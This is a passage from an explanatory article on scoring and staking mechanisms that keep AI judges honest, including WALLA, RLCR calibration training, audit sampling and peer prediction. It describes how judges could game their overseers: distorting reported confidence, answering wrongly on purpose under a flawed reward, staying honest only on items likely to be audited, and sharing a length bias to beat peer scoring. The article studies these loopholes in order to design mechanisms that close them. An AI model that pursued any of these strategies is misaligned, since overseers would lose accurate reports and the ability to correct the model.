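wᵢ × (sᵢ − Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ)

Judges that beat the stake-weighted average win money from those that fall short, and the payouts add up to zero. Here are the payouts in the drug-dose case if each judge stakes 1 and the score is 1 minus the squared error:

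| Reported chance that the answer is acceptable | Payout if it is acceptable | Payout if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| 65% | +0.29 | −0.16 |
| 2% | −0.55 | +0.26 |

The sure judge can lose about twice as much as it can win. If it is right on only 70% of such items, it earns an average of 0.02 per item by reporting 2%, but would earn 0.07 by reporting 30%, its actual error rate.

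The stakes themselves carry little information. If the other judges stake W in total and have an average score of s̄, judge i's payout can also be written as

[wᵢW / (wᵢ + W)] × (sᵢ − s̄)

The bracket grows with the judge's stake. A judge that expects to beat the others should therefore stake as much as the rules allow, and one that expects to do worse should stake nothing. A judge that expects a tiny advantage stakes the same amount and gets the same weight as one that expects a huge advantage.

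The rule also assumes that a judge would not change its mind if it saw the others' reports. Suppose a judge thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being acceptable, and it stakes 1. It expects the others, who have better evidence, to stake 3 in total if the answer is acceptable and 1 if it isn't. The bracket is then 0.75 if the answer is acceptable and 0.5 if it isn't. Because a good score pays more when the answer is acceptable, the judge does best by reporting 60% instead of the 50% it believes.

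### Stakes in proportion to expected advantage

Luo and colleagues change the payout to solve both problems. Their mechanism, called WALLA, pays judge i

wᵢ × (sᵢ − bᵢ − c × wᵢ)

The baseline bᵢ depends only on the other judges' predictions and stakes. The last term is a penalty that grows with the square of the judge's stake, at a rate c that the overseer sets.

A judge's prediction affects only sᵢ, so truthful prediction is a dominant strategy: it is best whatever the others do and however much the judge has staked. This remains true if the judge changes its belief after seeing other reports. To choose its stake, the judge compares its expected advantage A, which is its expected score minus the expected baseline, with the cost. Its expected payout is wA − cw², which is highest at

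w = A/(2c)

or at zero if A is negative. With c = ½, a judge that expects to beat the baseline by 0.1 stakes 0.1, and one that expects to beat it by 0.3 stakes 0.3 and gets three times the weight.

A judge's stake depends on its expected advantage over the baseline, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose the baseline is 0.8 and a judge assigns 98% confidence to its verdicts but is right only 70% of the time. Its expected score is 0.98, so it stakes 0.18. A calibrated judge with the same accuracy would stake nothing. The overconfident judge loses about 0.03 per item on average, which gives its owner a reason to recalibrate it.

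A judge that values influence can still distort its stake. If each unit of stake is worth v to it apart from the payout, it will stake (A + v)/(2c). With c = ½ and v = 0.1, a judge that expects to fall 0.05 short of the baseline (A = −0.05) would stake 0.05 instead of nothing. Its prediction would stay honest as long as it values only its weight and not which verdict is reached.

### How learned stakes performed

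Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which answered questions and did not grade other systems' answers. For each model, the experimenters trained a small network to set a stake based on the model's internal activations. The network learned from its past payouts, so the stakes are a kind of weight based on track record that varies from item to item.

The table compares WALLA's accuracy with that of equal weights, weights based on each model's confidence, and weights from a central network that took every model's activations as input. Each of WALLA's networks took input from only one model.

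| Test | Equal weights | Confidence weights | Central weights | WALLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one medical model, one given the relevant abstract | 71.7% | 79.2% | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Four models, one given the relevant abstract | 76.5% | 77.3% | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Four models, medical exam questions | 76.5% | 74.4% | 82.7% | 81.2% |
| Four models, academic subjects | 85.2% | 86.6% | 87.1% | 86.8% |
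| Four models, science questions from a new benchmark | 87.4% | 89.2% | 90.4% | 89.9% |

WALLA beat confidence weights on all five tests and came within three points of the central network. On the last two, however, the best single model scored slightly higher, at 87.2% and 90.4%. WALLA's combined probabilities were also less well calibrated than the central network's on all five.

Confidence weights failed most clearly on artificial forecasting problems in which evidence makes the right answer less certain. An uninformed model may put nearly all its probability on one outcome, while a model with the evidence spreads its probability across several. One of four copies of a model received the evidence, and confidence weighting gave that copy the lowest weight every time. The average distance between the combined forecast and the correct probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 44 with confidence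 weights, 33 with equal weights, 9 with WALLA and 6 with central weights. With twelve copies, the distance rose to 24 with WALLA but only to 8 with central weights.

These experiments don't test whether the mechanism keeps judges honest, because the underlying models stayed fixed and couldn't learn to misreport. Some stakes were also too high. On academic subjects, all four models had negative average payouts, although for two of them this could be chance. A participant that expects to lose should stake nothing. Luo and colleagues note that their training method pushes stakes towards zero only gently, which encourages models to keep taking part.

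### What the overseer pays for honesty

WALLA's payouts need not add up to zero, so the overseer may have to subsidise the judges. With c = ½ and scores between 0 and 1, the subsidy is at most 0.5 per item, regardless of how many judges take part or how much they stake. Doubling c halves this limit, but it also halves every stake and expected profit, so the judges have less reason to get their stakes right.

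The choice of baseline involves another trade-off. The version in the table, WALLA I, uses the stake-weighted average of the other judges' scores. This allows arbitrage, meaning a profit whatever the outcome. Suppose two judges have equal stakes and report 0% and 100%. One scores 1 and the other 0, so the baseline is 0.5. A third judge with no information can report 50%, score 0.75 either way, and profit by staking a small amount.

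WALLA II averages the others' predictions, then scores the average. In this example the average is 50%, which also scores 0.75, so the third judge gains nothing. But WALLA II lacks a property of WALLA I called normality, which means that a judge never expects to gain when another judge's prediction improves. The two versions had similar accuracy in the experiments, so an overseer can choose between them based on which kind of manipulation is more likely.

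### Training a model on a proper score

When the overseer also trains the judge, a proper score can serve directly as the training reward. Damani and colleagues developed a method called RLCR, which gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model says so, the expected reward is

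p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is right.

Tan and colleagues prove that the squared error can safely count no more than the point for a right answer. If it counts double, the expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative when the chance of success p is below ½, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns a higher reward. If the logarithmic score replaces the squared error, as in the badly designed reward described earlier, this happens whenever p is below about 65%. When they trained a small model on either score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets.

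A judge cannot exploit that loophole if it reports only the probability that a given answer is acceptable. Such a judge gives no answer of its own to get wrong deliberately, so an overseer can train it on the squared error alone.

Proper rewards can also differ in which mistakes they penalize most. When the true chance is 70%, squared error penalizes claiming 90% and claiming 50% equally. Another proper reward that Tan and colleagues tested penalizes claiming 90% nearly three times as much as claiming 50%. Models trained on rewards of this kind tended to be less overconfident, which suits a panel where overclaiming does more harm than underclaiming. On one set of mathematics problems, however, this reward lowered accuracy on the easiest questions to 33%, from 53% under a reward for correctness alone.

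RLCR worked well on questions like those in training. The model's calibration error was 3 points, compared with 37 after ordinary training, and it lost less than one point of accuracy. The gain carried over only partly to new tasks. On six other benchmarks, the error was 21 points, about half its level before training, and AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.68. Damani and colleagues say that the remaining error is often high and that the model may still be confident in several contradictory answers.

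The method may improve calibration without improving discrimination. In a later experiment, reported in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used RLCR on Qwen3-8B, a model that already reasons at length. The model's calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise. From an easier mathematics test to a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1% and average confidence by only 9.7%.

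Wang and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. Before training, the model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, so it rarely discovered that low confidence would score better on hard questions. They therefore first fine-tune the model on examples that cover the whole confidence scale. Each target is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result, so if the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 80% for a right response (halfway to 100%) and 30% for a wrong one (halfway to 0%). Adding this stage improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, including on kinds of questions absent from training.

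*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains a model's confidence separately from its answers, so that training one doesn't interfere with the other. It proves that the model's average confidence on a question then matches its success rate on that question. That would help an overseer tell easy questions from hard ones, but a model could meet this standard by stating the same confidence for every answer to a question, right or wrong.

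Using a judge's verdicts as a training reward adds another difficulty, because the answers it grades keep changing. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard, requiring the judge to stay calibrated as the model in training changes. Meeting this standard would probably require fresh scored examples throughout training.

### Finding an outcome to score against

Every method so far needs an outcome to score the judge against. Some outcomes arrive late, as when approved code fails months later. The overseer can hold the stakes until then, but may have replaced the judge by the time its score is known. The verdict itself can also prevent anyone from seeing the outcome. If the overseer discards every rejected answer, nobody learns which rejections were mistaken, and a judge can reject good answers at 99% confidence without being penalized. Checking a random sample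 of rejections would let the overseer penalize such mistakes.

An overseer can also score judges against random expert checks instead of outcomes. Suppose an expert checks a random 5% of items, chosen after the judges have reported, and the overseer multiplies those scores by 20. Each judge's expected score is the same as if the expert had checked everything, so honest reporting is still its best strategy. But the scores vary more, and a judge that can guess which items the expert will check needs to be honest only on those. The checked items also have to resemble the work being judged. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) predicts how well a panel will do, but its method needs labelled examples from each new subject.

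Judges learn to predict the auditor, including the auditor's mistakes. If the auditor marks one item in ten wrongly at random, a judge that is 98% sure scores best on average by reporting 88%. This distortion does little harm because it affects all judges alike and keeps their reports in the right order. But if elaborately written wrong answers fool the auditor, a proper scoring rule gives the best scores to the judges that approve those answers most confidently.

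Peer prediction scores each judge against another judge's report instead of against outcomes. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, half of all answers are acceptable, and each judge earns a point when they agree. If both are honest, they agree on 68% of items. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither judge gains by changing its reports alone. But approving everything is also an equilibrium, and it earns both judges more points because they agree on 100% of items, even though their reports then give no information about which answers are acceptable.

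The overseer can remove that reward by subtracting how often one judge's verdict matches the other's verdict on a different item. Approving everything then earns 1 − 1 = 0, and honest judging earns 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. But if both judges approve the longer half of the answers and reject the rest, they always agree on the same item and agree half the time on different items, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Judges that share a bias towards length would therefore earn more than honest judges, even if they never coordinated.
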